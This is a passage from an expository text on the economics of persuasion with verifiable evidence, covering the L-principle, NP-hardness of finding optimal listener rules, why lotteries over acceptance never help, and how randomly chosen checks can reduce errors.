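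Some patterns satisfy every constraint although no rule produces them. For example, the constraints allow the listener to reject a speaker with five favourable facts while accepting everyone with four, even though he can show whatever they can. Such an error isn't needed to satisfy the constraints, so the minimization removes it.

Without the whole-number condition, the L constraints give a lower bound on error for a listener who chooses at random what to check. With two aspects, this bound is exact, and the linear programme of the 2004 paper relies on it. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) showed that the bound can be too low with more aspects. Suppose there are three yes-or-no facts, all eight states are equally likely, and the request is justified if the number of favourable facts is even, counting zero as even. The listener can check one fact. Every L contains at least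 two unjustified states, so an error of 1/2 in each of the four unjustified states satisfies the constraints and gives an error probability of 1/4. But an unjustified speaker needs to lie about only one fact, and a random check misses the lie two times out of three. The best rule has an error probability of 1/3.

Sher proved that the constraints are sufficient for all problems of this type only if the listener can check all but one of the aspects. He also noticed that the 2004 paper's brief extension to more than two aspects left out some Ls, including those in which each unjustified state shares just one aspect with the justified state. Adding these Ls does not make the constraints sufficient in general.

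### How hard the search is

An integer programme can be short to write down but take far too long to solve. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a huge class of other problems, many of which have no known efficient method. Whether such methods exist is the open question of whether P equals NP.

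Sher proved that finding the best rule in the speaker-shows model is NP-hard. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) give a version of the argument in which each speaker has at most two pieces of evidence. In terms of hiring, suppose each applicant may show one certificate. Every unqualified applicant holds one certificate, which no other unqualified applicant holds, and every qualified applicant holds two. All applicants are equally likely.

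If the employer accepts a certificate, she wrongly hires the one unqualified applicant who holds it. If she accepts neither of a qualified applicant's certificates, she wrongly rejects him. Adding one of his certificates to her list would then remove at least one error and create only one. So some best list rejects no qualified applicant, and she has to find the smallest set of certificates that includes at least one from each qualified applicant's pair. If we draw certificates as points and qualified applicants as lines between them, this is the "vertex cover" problem, which is NP-hard. Each line and its two end points correspond to an L.

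The listener might settle for a rule that is nearly as good as the best. Hoefer and colleagues measure a rule by how often the listener is right when she uses it. If she ignores the evidence and either accepts everyone or rejects everyone, whichever is right more often, she is right at least half the time. The best rule can at most be right every time, so she does at least half as well as she would with it. They proved that, for any constant ε between 0 and 1, finding a rule within a factor of 2 − ε of the best is NP-hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee much more than half the best rule's accuracy in every case.

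The proof constructs problems in which justified and unjustified requests are equally likely. The statements fall into groups, and each justified speaker can make any statement from his own group. The listener wants to accept one statement from each group, chosen so that few unjustified speakers can make any of them. In some of these problems, such a choice exists, and it makes her almost always right. In others, accepting statements from even a small share of the groups means accepting nearly all the unjustified speakers, and she can hardly do better than a coin toss. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.

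Better guarantees are possible when each speaker has few statements to choose from. If no speaker has more than d, Hoefer and colleagues can get within a factor of 2 − 1/d². Their method solves the problem with fractions allowed, then randomly decides which statements go on the list, and keeps the result if it beats accepting or rejecting everyone. The finished rule involves no randomness. For d = 5 the factor is 1.96, barely better than 2. For d = 2 they get within 1.1 by using a stronger technique, semidefinite programming, which represents each statement as a vector instead of a number. The 1.1 guarantee covers every finite problem in which the speaker shows one of two aspects.

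A method whose accuracy is within a small factor of the best rule's can still make many more errors. If the best rule is right 99 per cent of the time, a method within a factor of 1.1 might be right only 90 per cent of the time, making ten times as many errors.

### When the best rule is easy to find

The search is easy when the evidence satisfies a condition Sher calls *foresight*. Every justified speaker must have a statement that is hardest to imitate, meaning that any unjustified speaker who can make it can also make all of the justified speaker's other statements. For example, documents might be ranked by how hard they are to forge, so that anyone who can forge one can also forge all the easier ones. The listener then only has to decide whether a speaker's hardest document is hard enough to forge.

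Under foresight, every minimal L consists of one justified state and one unjustified state. For each such pair of states, the listener must either reject the justified speaker or accept the unjustified one. Sher showed that minimizing the total error is then equivalent to finding the smallest total capacity of pipes that must be closed to block the flow through a network, a problem for which efficient methods have long existed. The five-facts problem does not satisfy foresight, because a speaker with facts 1, 2 and 3 can show three pairs of facts, and for each pair there is an unjustified speaker who can show that pair but not the other two.

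Random checking also makes the computation easier. Sher proved that if the speaker makes a claim and the listener can then choose at random which evidence to request, an efficient method finds the best rule even without foresight. The errors no longer have to be whole numbers, so an ordinary linear programme is enough.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, studied a related problem, in which each person can pretend to be only certain other people. They also found hardness results when the revelation principle need not hold. But they give an efficient algorithm for finding the best deterministic rule when everyone wants the same outcome and the rule must make truthful reporting optimal.

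### If the speaker commits instead

Hoefer and colleagues compare the listener's problem with one in which the speaker commits in advance to which evidence he will show in each state. The speaker wants his request accepted as often as possible, and the listener accepts whenever the evidence makes a justified request at least as likely as an unjustified one. A prosecutor with a fixed policy on what to present in court would be in the speaker's position.

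The speaker's problem is much harder to approximate than the listener's. The listener can always be right half the time, but the speaker has no similar guarantee. It is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the speaker's best policy, where n grows with the size of the problem, so the approximation guarantee gets worse without limit as problems get larger.

The hard part is choosing which statements should persuade. A statement can persuade only if the justified speakers who use it outweigh the unjustified ones. A justified speaker who uses one statement can't also count toward another, so making one statement persuasive may prevent another from being persuasive. Once the persuasive statements are chosen, a linear programme gives the best policy.

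Some conditions help one side and not the other, as these results from Hoefer and colleagues and from Sher show:

| Kind of problem | Listener commits to a rule | Speaker commits to a policy |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Factor of 2, and no better | Factor of about n, and hardly better |
| At most two statements per state | Factor of 1.1 | As hard as with no restriction |
| Foresight | Exact solution | As hard as with no restriction |
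| Only one justified state | Exact solution | NP-hard, but as close as desired |
| Only one unjustified state | Exact solution | Exact solution |
| Some statement is available to everyone | As hard as with no restriction | Exact solution |
| The speaker can prove anything true | Exact solution, no errors | Exact solution |

Every speaker can stay silent, but this option does not help the listener. If she accepted silence, she would have to accept every speaker, and if she rejects it, she still has to judge all the other statements. A speaker who can commit can use silence to pool justified and unjustified cases in a proportion the listener will just barely accept, so he no longer has to spread his justified cases over many different statements.

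## Why accepting by lot never helps

A listener who is unsure about a piece of evidence might compromise by accepting it some of the time. In the five-facts problem with two facts shown, suppose she accepts any pair of favourable facts with probability q. She then errs with probability q in each of the ten states with exactly two favourable facts, and with probability 1 − q in each of the 16 states where the request is justified. Her expected number of errors over the 32 states is

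10q + 16(1 − q) = 16 − 6q.

This falls steadily as q rises, so if she treats all pairs alike, she should always accept them. If there were more unjustified states than justified ones, it would rise with q instead, and she should always reject them. An intermediate q is not best in either case.

Glazer and Rubinstein proved in 2006 that every speaker-shows problem with finitely many states has at least one deterministic optimal rule, however many kinds of evidence there are. Other optimal rules may use random acceptance, but they do no better. For example, the employer who wants two good records has an error probability of 1/4 whether she rejects everyone or accepts anyone with a good first record. If she accepts a good first record with probability q, her error probability is (1 − q)/4 + q/4, which is still 1/4.

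### Removing the lotteries one level at a time

The proof starts from an optimal rule, which exists when there are finitely many states. Two statements that are available in exactly the same states are interchangeable, so the listener needs only one of them. That leaves finitely many statements, so a rule is a finite list of numbers from 0 to 1. The error probability changes continuously with these numbers, so it has a minimum.

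Now suppose the rule includes some acceptance probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Let α be the lowest of these and β the next level above it, or 1 if there is none. Consider the states in which the speaker's best evidence earns him exactly α. Let a be the total probability of the justified states in this group and r the total probability of the unjustified ones. The group contributes

a(1 − α) + rα = a + (r − a)α

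to the error probability. This is a straight line in α. If a is at least as large as r, the listener can raise α to β without adding error. If a is smaller, she can lower it to 0.

Neither change affects anyone outside the group. A speaker with better evidence already has a chance of at least β, so he gains nothing by switching. A speaker whose best evidence gives him no chance has no evidence at level α to show. If the listener lowers α to 0, speakers in the group can't do better by showing other evidence, because none of it gave them a chance above α, the lowest positive level.

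Each step removes one intermediate level, so after finitely many steps none are left. The resulting rule is deterministic and has no more error than the original.

Suppose, for example, that an employer receives applications from 100 equally likely applicants, each of whom can show one document. Everyone who has a portfolio also has a letter of recommendation, but there is no other overlap. She starts with this rule:

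| Applicant's best document | Qualified | Unqualified | Chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma | 10 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Portfolio | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Letter | 10 | 15 | 0.2 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 |

She can expect 40 errors. Letters have the lowest intermediate chance of acceptance, 0.2. Most applicants with letters are qualified, but those who also have portfolios show the portfolio instead. Of the 25 who rely on the letter, 15 are unqualified, so she stops accepting letters, and the expected number of errors falls to 39. Portfolios now have the lowest intermediate chance. Twice as many qualified as unqualified applicants show them, so she raises their chance to 0.8, and the expected number of errors falls to 36. Diplomas and portfolios now have the same chance, so their holders form one group with 30 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants. She therefore accepts both documents every time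 and makes 35 errors.

Accepting only portfolios, another deterministic rule, would do better still. She would make 30 errors: ten wrong hires and 20 rejections of qualified applicants with a diploma or only a letter. The steps never make a rule worse, but they don't always lead to the best one. The theorem still holds because its proof starts from a rule that is already optimal.

We can also see why chance is useless here by carrying out the employer's original lottery differently. Let her draw a number u at random between 0 and 1, then accept every document whose chance in the table is at least u. A diploma still succeeds with probability 0.8, a portfolio with 0.5 and a letter with 0.2. But each draw now gives a deterministic rule:

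| Number drawn | Documents she accepts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Diploma, portfolio, letter | 40 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Diploma, portfolio | 35 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Diploma | 45 |
| Above 0.8 | None | 40 |

An applicant would gain nothing by learning u before he chose a document. Whenever she accepts any of his documents, she also accepts the one with the highest chance of acceptance, which he would have shown anyway. So the original rule is an average of these four rules, weighted by how often each comes up, and 40 is the average of their errors. At least one of the four must do at least as well as the average, and here the second does better. The rule that accepts only portfolios never comes up, because the original rule favours diplomas over them.

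This argument fails for random checking, where hiding the draw from the speaker can make a difference.

### Which bridges to open

Glazer and Rubinstein also restate the listener's problem in terms of bridges, and they use this version in their proof about commitment. Travellers want to cross a river. Only some are welcome on the other side, but the official in charge of the bridges can't tell which. Each traveller can use only certain bridges. The official decides how likely each bridge is to be open, and each traveller goes to whichever of his usable bridges is most likely to be open.

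The bridges correspond to pieces of evidence, and crossing corresponds to acceptance. The official wants to maximize the net flow, the number of welcome travellers who cross minus the number of unwelcome ones. Her errors are the welcome travellers who are left behind and the unwelcome ones who cross, so

errors = all welcome travellers − net flow.

A policy with the largest net flow therefore has the fewest errors.

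Suppose that 30 welcome travellers can use only the east bridge, 20 welcome travellers can use only the west bridge, and 25 unwelcome travellers can use either. If the east bridge is open with probability e and the west bridge with probability w, the expected net flow is

30e + 20w − 25 · max(e, w).

Opening only the east bridge gives a net flow of 5, and opening only the west bridge gives −5. If the official keeps the east bridge open all the time and the west bridge open half the time, the net flow is 30 + 10 − 25 = 15. The unwelcome travellers all go to the east bridge, where they are sure to cross, so everyone waiting at the west bridge is welcome. She therefore gains by opening the west bridge more often. With both bridges always open, the net flow is 25, the highest possible.

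The lottery at the west bridge held back only people she wanted to let in. At a bridge with a mixed crowd, a lottery would hold back the same share of both kinds of traveller. To change the mix at a bridge, she has to make some people go elsewhere. Travellers switch only when one bridge becomes more likely to be open than another, so the mix depends on how the bridges rank. While the ranking stays the same, the net flow is linear in each bridge's probability of being open, and she can move that probability in the better direction until it reaches 0, 1 or the level of another bridge. From then on, she can move bridges at the same level together.

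### What the proof assumes

If there are infinitely many states, an optimal rule may not exist. Suppose an applicant is qualified with probability 1/2, and a qualified applicant has infinitely many certificates, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each certificate, there is also one kind of unqualified applicant who has only that certificate. These kinds have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If the employer accepts only certificate 10, she makes very few errors, but she would make fewer by accepting only certificate 11. She can get as close to zero error as she likes but can't reach it, because any certificate she accepts lets in someone unqualified.

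Glazer and Rubinstein therefore prove a slightly weaker result for infinite problems. For any positive margin, some deterministic rule comes within that margin of the lowest error probability that rules with or without lotteries can approach. To find one, the listener takes a rule that is nearly as good as possible and rounds each acceptance probability down to a multiple of 1/n. This adds at most 1/n to the error probability and leaves finitely many levels, which she can remove as before. This result is enough for the problem about the median of three numbers. If a rule with lotteries had an error probability below 1/4 there, some deterministic rule would too, but counting errors in whole numbers shows that none does.

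If some errors are worse than others, the proof still works, but the listener compares the expected losses in each group instead of the probabilities alone. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives an example with unequal losses, in which a manufacturer asks the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify an aircraft design. The design is equally likely to be good or bad. The regulator's payoff is 1 for approving a good design, −2 for approving a bad one, and 0 for rejecting either. A manufacturer with a bad design has evidence of its faults with probability 2/3 but can withhold it. If the regulator approves silent manufacturers with probability q, they all do best to stay silent, and the expected payoff is q(1/2 − 2/2) = −q/2, which is highest at q = 0. Other losses would change the slope, but the expected payoff would still be a straight line in q.

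Accepting by lot can help a listener who has an aim other than minimizing the total loss from her errors. Suppose every speaker has the same single statement available, and she wants to keep the larger of two rates as low as possible: the share of justified requests she rejects and the share of unjustified requests she accepts. If she always accepts or always rejects, one of the rates is 1, but if she accepts at random half the time, both are 1/2.

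This result requires the speaker to care only about being accepted. His attitude to risk doesn't matter, because with two possible outcomes everyone prefers the higher chance of the better one. But accepting by lot can help if presenting evidence takes effort. Suppose qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely and all of them can prepare a portfolio. This takes the qualified no effort, but for the unqualified the effort offsets 60 per cent of the value of the job. If the employer hires everyone who submits a portfolio, they all submit one and she errs half the time, as she would if she hired no one. If she instead hires a random selection of slightly fewer than 60 per cent of those who submit portfolios, the unqualified no longer find it worth the effort. She wrongly rejects just over 40 per cent of the qualified, so her error probability is just over 0.2. The lottery works because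 the lower chance of a job deters only the applicants for whom preparing a portfolio takes effort, and it would deter no one if presenting evidence were effortless for everyone.

### More than two actions

The listener may have more than two options, as when an employer has both a senior and a junior post to fill. Glazer and Rubinstein give a problem with three actions in which their result about commitment fails and choosing at random can help the listener.

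Suppose that 40 per cent of applicants are suited to a senior post and 60 per cent to a junior post. All of them prefer the senior post to the junior one, and the junior one to nothing. Everyone can show a diploma, but only those suited to the junior post can show a trade certificate instead. The employer gains 1 if she puts someone in the right post, loses 1 if she puts someone in the wrong post, and gets 0 if she turns someone away.

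If she gives the senior post to anyone with a diploma, the applicants with certificates hide them and show their diplomas, and her expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Her best deterministic rule is to give the junior post to anyone who shows a certificate and turn everyone else away. She then gets 0.6, but she never fills the senior post.

Now suppose applicants value the junior post half as much as the senior one. The employer can toss a coin for each applicant who shows a diploma and either give him the senior post or turn him away. An applicant with a certificate values the coin toss exactly as much as the junior post, so he is willing to show the certificate. He strictly prefers to show it if she makes the odds of getting the senior post slightly worse than even. Her expected payoff rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8. More generally, if the junior post is worth a fraction v of the senior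 one, she can offer the senior post with probability v and get 0.6 + 0.4v.

Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, identified the key condition under which a listener with several actions has no use for such a lottery: the listener's payoff must be a concave function of the speaker's. This can be checked for a given state by plotting each action as a point, with the speaker's payoff on the horizontal axis and the listener's on the vertical axis. The condition holds if no point lies below a straight line between two others. For applicants suited to the junior post, the three points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1) and (1, −1), and the middle one lies above the line between the other two. For those suited to the senior post, they are (0, 0), (1/2, −1) and (1, 1), and the middle one lies below the line, so the condition fails.

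Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) explain in *Evidence Games* that concavity means the listener does at least as well, in every state, with a sure action as with any lottery that is worth the same to the speaker. In one of their examples, a dean wants to pay a professor as close to his market value as possible, and her loss is the square of the difference. Suppose she responds to a piece of evidence by tossing a coin between a salary of 40 and a salary of 80. If professors care about their expected salary, she can offer 60 instead without changing which evidence anyone shows. Her expected loss falls from 400 to 0 for a professor worth 60, and from 1,300 to 900 for one worth 90. The reduction is 400 whatever the professor is worth, so she does better by offering 60 even if she doesn't know his value.

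If the dean could pay only 40, 50 or 80, she could not offer a sure salary of 60. But she could replace the coin toss between 40 and 80 with a lottery between 50 and 80 that has the same expected value, and concavity makes this no worse for her. The argument for two actions then applies. Between two neighbouring salaries, her expected loss is linear in the odds, so she can shift the odds in at least one direction without increasing the loss, until the lottery disappears or matches her response to some other evidence.

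The condition always holds when there are only two actions, because two points lie on a straight line and a straight line is concave. Sher's result therefore includes the 2006 theorem as a special case.

The listener can also do without lotteries under conditions other than concavity. Suppose there are three actions, and in every state a certain lottery between the two extreme actions is at least as good for the listener as the middle action, and worth the same to the speaker. She can then give up the middle action, and she doesn't need a lottery between the two that remain. Hart and colleagues cover both cases with a broader condition. It requires that, for each level of the speaker's payoff, the same response be best for the listener in every state. The employer with two posts doesn't meet this condition, because she would rather toss the coin than give the junior post to an applicant suited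 to the senior one, but would rather give the junior post to an applicant suited to it than toss the coin.

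## Why choosing the check by lot can help

An employer who accepts documents by lot can announce the result of her draw in advance without changing how applicants behave. But if she draws lots to decide which former employer to call, announcing the result early does change their behavior. An applicant who knows that she will call the first employer can say whatever he likes about the second job, so she learns nothing from that part of his story. If he has to speak before he knows whom she will call, a lie about either job may lose him the post.

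Glazer and Rubinstein use the two witnesses to show how choosing the check by lot can help. A judge wants to release a suspect if the witnesses' testimonies differ. Each testimony takes the value 1, 2 or 3, all nine combinations are equally likely, and she can investigate only one witness. She asks the suspect's lawyer, who knows both testimonies, what each witness said. If he says the testimonies agree, she holds the suspect. If he says they differ, she tosses a fair coin to choose a witness and releases the suspect if the lawyer described that witness's testimony correctly.

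When the testimonies differ, the lawyer can tell the truth and be sure to succeed. When they agree, he has to misreport at least one of them. He does best to misreport only one, for example by claiming 2 and 3 when both are 2, and the check then exposes him half the time. So the judge errs with probability 1/2 in each of the three states where the testimonies agree, and her overall error probability is 1.5/9, or 1/6.

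A single testimony doesn't help the listener judge whether the two testimonies differ, because the chance that they do is 2/3 whatever one witness said. But if a check confirms the lawyer's claim, the chance rises to 4/5. His description of the other witness is now evidence too, because he gave it without knowing which witness she would investigate. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) call the lottery a verification device. It leads the speaker to pass on more information than the listener eventually verifies.

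If the lawyer can predict the check, the judge's rule reduces to a list of persuasive testimonies. An optimal rule is to release the suspect whenever the lawyer can show a testimony other than 1. The judge then errs only at (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the error probability is 2/9. No list does better. If she decides correctly in two of the agreeing states, say (1, 1) and (2, 2), then neither a 1 nor a 2 is persuasive from either witness, so she wrongly holds the suspect at (1, 2) and (2, 1). If she decides correctly in at most one agreeing state, she errs in at least two.

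The gap widens as the number of possible testimonies grows. With ten testimonies, the coin leads to five errors in 100 states, while the best list leads to nine.

The coin doesn't help in every problem where one fact is uninformative. Suppose the judge wants to release the suspect only if the testimonies agree. Then six states are unjustified and three are justified. In each unjustified state the lawyer can misreport one testimony and succeed half the time, so the coin leads to three errors. Holding everyone also leads to three errors, and we know from the disjoint Ls that this is optimal.

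### Naming several facts and checking one

Suppose a request is justified if at least two of three yes-or-no facts are favourable, and each fact is favourable with probability 1/2. The best deterministic rule errs in two of the eight states, so its error probability is 1/4. The listener can instead ask the speaker to name two favourable facts and toss a coin to decide which one to check. Only a speaker with exactly one favourable fact can then mislead her, and he succeeds half the time. This is the case in three of the eight states, so the error probability falls to 3/16.

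The same rule produces an expected 1.5 errors in every eight combinations when applied to the median of three numbers, which is the lowest total the L constraints allow.

In the five-facts problem, where the request is justified if at least three facts are favourable, the listener can ask the speaker to name three and check one of those at random. Every justified speaker succeeds. A speaker with two favourable facts succeeds with probability 2/3, and a speaker with one succeeds with probability 1/3. Ten states have two favourable facts and five have one, so the expected number of errors is 20/3 + 5/3 = 25/3. The error probability is 25/96, or about 26 per cent, compared with 10/32, or about 31 per cent, for the best deterministic rule.

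Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, studied rules of this form for a buyer who can check one attribute of a product. The seller names the k best attributes without ranking them or saying how many are good, and the buyer checks one of the k at random. The number k matters a great deal in the five-facts problem:

| Facts the speaker names | Expected wrong acceptances | Expected wrong rejections | Error probability |
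|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 46.9% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0 | 39.1% |
| 3 | 8.33 | 0 | 26.0% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 27.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 31.3% |

If the speaker names only one fact, he knows which one she will check, so a single favourable fact is again enough to persuade her. If he has to name all five, she might as well pick a fact to check before he speaks. Naming three works best because a request is justified only when at least three facts are favourable. A speaker with a justified request can name three facts that are all favourable, while any other speaker has to lie about at least one.

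A bound from Ball and Gao shows that no other rule does better. Let q(j) be the average chance of acceptance over the states with j favourable facts. Then

q(j − 1) ≥ ((j − 1)/j) · q(j).

If one of a speaker's j favourable facts had been unfavourable, he could still make the same claim, and he would do worse only if the listener checked that fact. Averaged over the j facts he might have lacked, his chance of acceptance would fall by at most 1/j of its original value.

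It follows that q(2) is at least 2/3 of q(3), and q(1) at least 1/3 of q(3). The expected number of errors is therefore at least

10(1 − q(3)) + 10 · (2/3)q(3) + 5 · (1/3)q(3) = 10 − (5/3)q(3),

which is never below 25/3. Ball and Gao state the bound for a buyer who can't commit, but it relies only on the speaker's incentives, so it also holds for a listener who can.

### The linear programme

For problems with two aspects and finitely many states, Glazer and Rubinstein gave a general method. The listener solves

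minimize Σ p(x) · κ(x)

subject to κ(i, j) + κ(i, s) + κ(t, j) ≥ 1 for every L, and κ(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.

Here κ(x) is the probability of an error in state x. The L-principle implies that the errors of any rule satisfy these constraints, so no rule can have a lower error probability than the solution. The remaining step is to show that some rule attains it.

To build the rule, let a(i) be the smallest κ among the unjustified states whose first aspect has value i, or 1 if there are none. Define b(j) in the same way for value j of the second aspect. The listener rejects any speaker who claims an unjustified state. If he claims a justified state (i, j), she checks the first aspect with probability at most a(i) and the second with probability at most b(j), and makes the two probabilities add up to as close to 1 as these limits allow. With any remaining probability, she rejects him without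 a check. If she checks, she accepts him when the check confirms his claim.

An unjustified speaker has to lie about at least one aspect. If the true state is (i, s) and he lies only about the second aspect, he passes only when she checks the first. This happens with probability at most a(i), which by definition is no larger than κ(i, s). The same reasoning applies to a lie about only the first aspect, and a speaker who lies about both never passes. A justified speaker who tells the truth in state (i, j) succeeds with probability a(i) + b(j), or with certainty if the sum exceeds 1. Since the constraints require κ(i, j) + a(i) + b(j) to be at least 1, she rejects him with probability at most κ(i, j). The rule therefore does at least as well as the solution in every state.

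For the two witnesses, one solution puts κ = 1/2 in every state where the testimonies agree and 0 elsewhere. Every a(i) and b(j) is then 1/2, and the construction gives the coin toss. In the earlier problem with two scores from 1 to 5 and a required sum of 7, a solution puts κ = 1 in the five states where the employer errs and 0 elsewhere. The only unjustified state with a first score of 5 is (5, 1), so a(5) = 1. Likewise, b(5) = 1, and all the other values are 0. Under the construction, she then checks a 5 and accepts if it is real, without a lottery. She doesn't have to decide beforehand whether she needs a lottery.

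The numbers a(i) and b(j) work like weights attached to the facts. A justified speaker gets the sum of his two weights, up to a maximum of 1, because he can tell the truth about both aspects. An unjustified speaker gets at most the larger of his two weights, because he can tell the truth about only one. The expected error is

Σ over A of p · max(0, 1 − a − b) + Σ over R of p · max(a, b),

where a and b are the weights of the two facts in each state. Under a deterministic rule every weight is 0 or 1. A second fact then adds nothing to a persuasive first one, so a speaker with two persuasive facts does no better than a speaker with one. With weights of 1/2, a truthful speaker with two such facts is certain of acceptance, and a liar has only an even chance.

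### Why a fair coin is enough

A linear programme could in principle call for awkward probabilities such as 0.37. Alon, in *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics- II*, proved a result that rules this out for two aspects. At every corner of the region that the constraints define, each κ(x) is 0, 1/2 or 1, and a linear programme of this kind always has a solution at a corner. So the listener needs at most one toss of a fair coin. When she hears a claim of a justified state, she does one of four things:

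- She rejects it.
- She rejects it half the time and otherwise checks one particular aspect.
- She checks each aspect half the time.
- She checks one particular aspect for certain.

Some best rule uses only the weights 0, 1/2 and 1, which is where the 1/2 comes from. Suppose a best rule gives some facts a weight of 0.3, and the listener raises all of these weights by the same small amount while lowering any weights of 0.7 by that amount. The formula for the error depends on which of two weights is larger and on whether two weights add up to 1. Equal weights stay equal, a 0.3 and a 0.7 still add up to 1, and a small enough change leaves all other comparisons as they were. The error therefore changes linearly, so the listener can move the weights in at least one direction without increasing it. She continues until the two groups reach 0 and 1, meet at 1/2, or join another level of weights.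 Each round removes a level, until only 0, 1/2 and 1 remain.

The argument resembles the one that eliminated random acceptance in the speaker-shows model, where a level could move all the way to 0 or 1. Here, 0.3 and 0.7 have to move in opposite directions, because a truthful speaker can combine them. They may meet at 0.5, and from there the error could increase whether all the levels are raised or all are lowered.

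Glazer and Rubinstein first conjectured something stronger, that every justified speaker would be either certainly accepted or certainly rejected, and only unjustified speakers would ever have an even chance. Alon showed that they were partly right. Glazer and Rubinstein's paper includes a grid of 56 states in which every optimal rule rejects at least one justified speaker sometimes but not always. The second of the four responses applies here.

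With more than two aspects, a fair coin may not be enough. In the five-facts problem, the best rule makes 25/3 errors in expectation. This is not a multiple of 1/2, so a fair coin cannot produce it, and the listener needs a three-way lottery.

### How badly the listener can do

Random checking also limits the listener's error probability in the worst case. Let δ be the probability that the request is justified. A listener who rejects everyone errs with probability δ. If she instead asks for a claim and checks either aspect with probability 1/2, she accepts every justified speaker and at most half of the unjustified ones, so she errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. Rejecting everyone therefore keeps her error probability to 1/3 or less when δ ≤ 1/3, and random checking does so when δ ≥ 1/3.

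Glazer and Rubinstein note that the listener can't always do better than that. When she wants two testimonies to agree and each takes one of three values, the lowest possible error probability is 1/3.

The same argument works for n aspects. If she checks each with probability 1/n, a speaker who lies about one of them escapes with probability (n − 1)/n. Her error probability is then at most the smaller of δ and (1 − δ)(n − 1)/n. These are equal when

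δ = (n − 1)/(2n − 1),

and this is also the bound on her error. It is 2/5 for three aspects, 4/9 for five, and approaches 1/2 as n grows. With many aspects, then, a single check guarantees hardly anything beyond what she could achieve by accepting or rejecting everyone.

The bound for three aspects is also exact. Let each aspect be a whole number from 0 to 4, with all combinations equally likely, and let the request be justified if the sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. An unjustified speaker can claim to be in a justified state by changing any one of his three numbers. On average, this gives him at least two thirds of a justified speaker's chance of acceptance. There are three unjustified states for every two justified ones, and 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the listener wrongly accepts at least as many requests as she rightly accepts. She can therefore do no better than reject every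 request, which is a mistake two times in five.

### When the listener needs no lottery

For the employer who wants two scores to add up to at least 1, a fixed threshold of 2/3 is as good as any rule with lotteries. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that this holds for a class of problems. Let the two aspects be numbers between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. Suppose that raising either aspect never makes a justified request unjustified, and that the unjustified states form a closed, convex set, meaning it includes its boundary and every straight line between two of its points. Then some optimal rule sets a threshold for each aspect and accepts anyone who can show that either aspect is above its threshold.

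If both thresholds are below 1, the earlier test for a single fact determines them. Suppose the second job counts double, so the employer wants x₁ + 2x₂ to be at least 1. Applying the test to each score gives thresholds of 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. The employer's errors form three triangles with an area of 1/36 each, so the error probability is 1/12, and no lottery can reduce it.

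Convexity fails when two middling values are good enough but one very high value can't make up for a very low one. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with two scores from 1 to 5. The request is unjustified if either score is 1, or if both are 2, and justified in the other 15 of the 25 states. So (1, 5) and (5, 1) are unjustified, but (3, 3), halfway between them, is justified.

If the employer chooses the check by tossing a coin, she errs half the time in every unjustified state except (1, 1), where an applicant would have to lie about both scores. There are nine such states, so she makes 4.5 errors in total, and the Ls in this problem show that no rule makes fewer. A deterministic rule makes a whole number of errors, so at least five. She makes exactly five if she always checks the first score and accepts anything above 1, because she then wrongly accepts (2, 2) and the four applicants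 with a higher first score and a second score of 1.

The coin has an advantage in this problem only because (2, 2) is unjustified. If it were justified, both rules would make four errors. Making it unjustified adds one error under the fixed rule but only half an error under the coin. The coin therefore reduces the error probability only slightly, from 20 to 18 per cent, whereas for the two witnesses the probability falls from 22 to 17 per cent.

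The result doesn't extend to three aspects. When a request needs at least two of three yes-or-no facts to be true, the speaker is still trying to show that an average is high enough, but tossing a coin to choose which fact to check reduces the error from 1/4 to 3/16.

Even when a lottery doesn't reduce the listener's errors, the speaker may care whether she uses one. In another example from the 2004 paper, two scores again run from 1 to 5, and the request is justified if their sum is 6, 8 or 10. The employer can accept anyone who shows a 5, or she can check a claim at random. She expects eight errors per 25 applicants under either rule. The first rule accepts 9 of the 25, and half of the errors are wrong rejections. The second accepts 17, and all of the errors are wrong acceptances. An employer who minimizes errors is indifferent between the two, but an applicant who doesn't yet know his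 scores would much prefer the second.

### One programme for both models

Sher combined the two models. In his version, the speaker may have any kind of evidence, as in the speaker-shows model. The speaker first claims to be in some state. The listener then either rejects him outright or requests a piece of evidence that he would have if his claim were true, and she accepts if he produces it. For example, a job candidate who stresses analytical skill may have to solve a puzzle on the spot, and one who stresses leadership may have to explain how she would run a project.

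Let β(x, m) be the probability that the listener requests evidence m after a claim that the state is x. Sher's programme minimizes Σ p(x) · μ(x) under two conditions, besides the requirement that no probability be negative:

- For each justified state x, 1 − μ(x) is the sum of β(x, m) over all the evidence available in x.
- For each justified state x and unjustified state y, μ(y) is at least the sum of β(x, m) over the evidence available in both.

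Under the first condition, a justified speaker who tells the truth fails only if the listener rejects him outright. Under the second, an unjustified speaker can imitate any justified one and succeeds whenever the listener requests evidence he has. The programme's solution is the best rule with random requests. If every β must be 0 or 1, the speaker can foresee each request, and the solution is instead the best rule for the speaker-shows model.

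Sher also proved that the listener can do no better by designing a conversation with more rounds of claims and questions than with one claim and one request, as long as the total amount of evidence the speaker may present stays the same.

The programme also handles problems for which the L constraints are too weak, such as the one where the listener should accept only if an even number of the three facts are favourable. The best deterministic rule for that problem accepts anyone who can show an unfavourable fact. Its only errors are accepting the three speakers with exactly one favourable fact, so its error probability is 3/8, compared with 1/3 under random checking.

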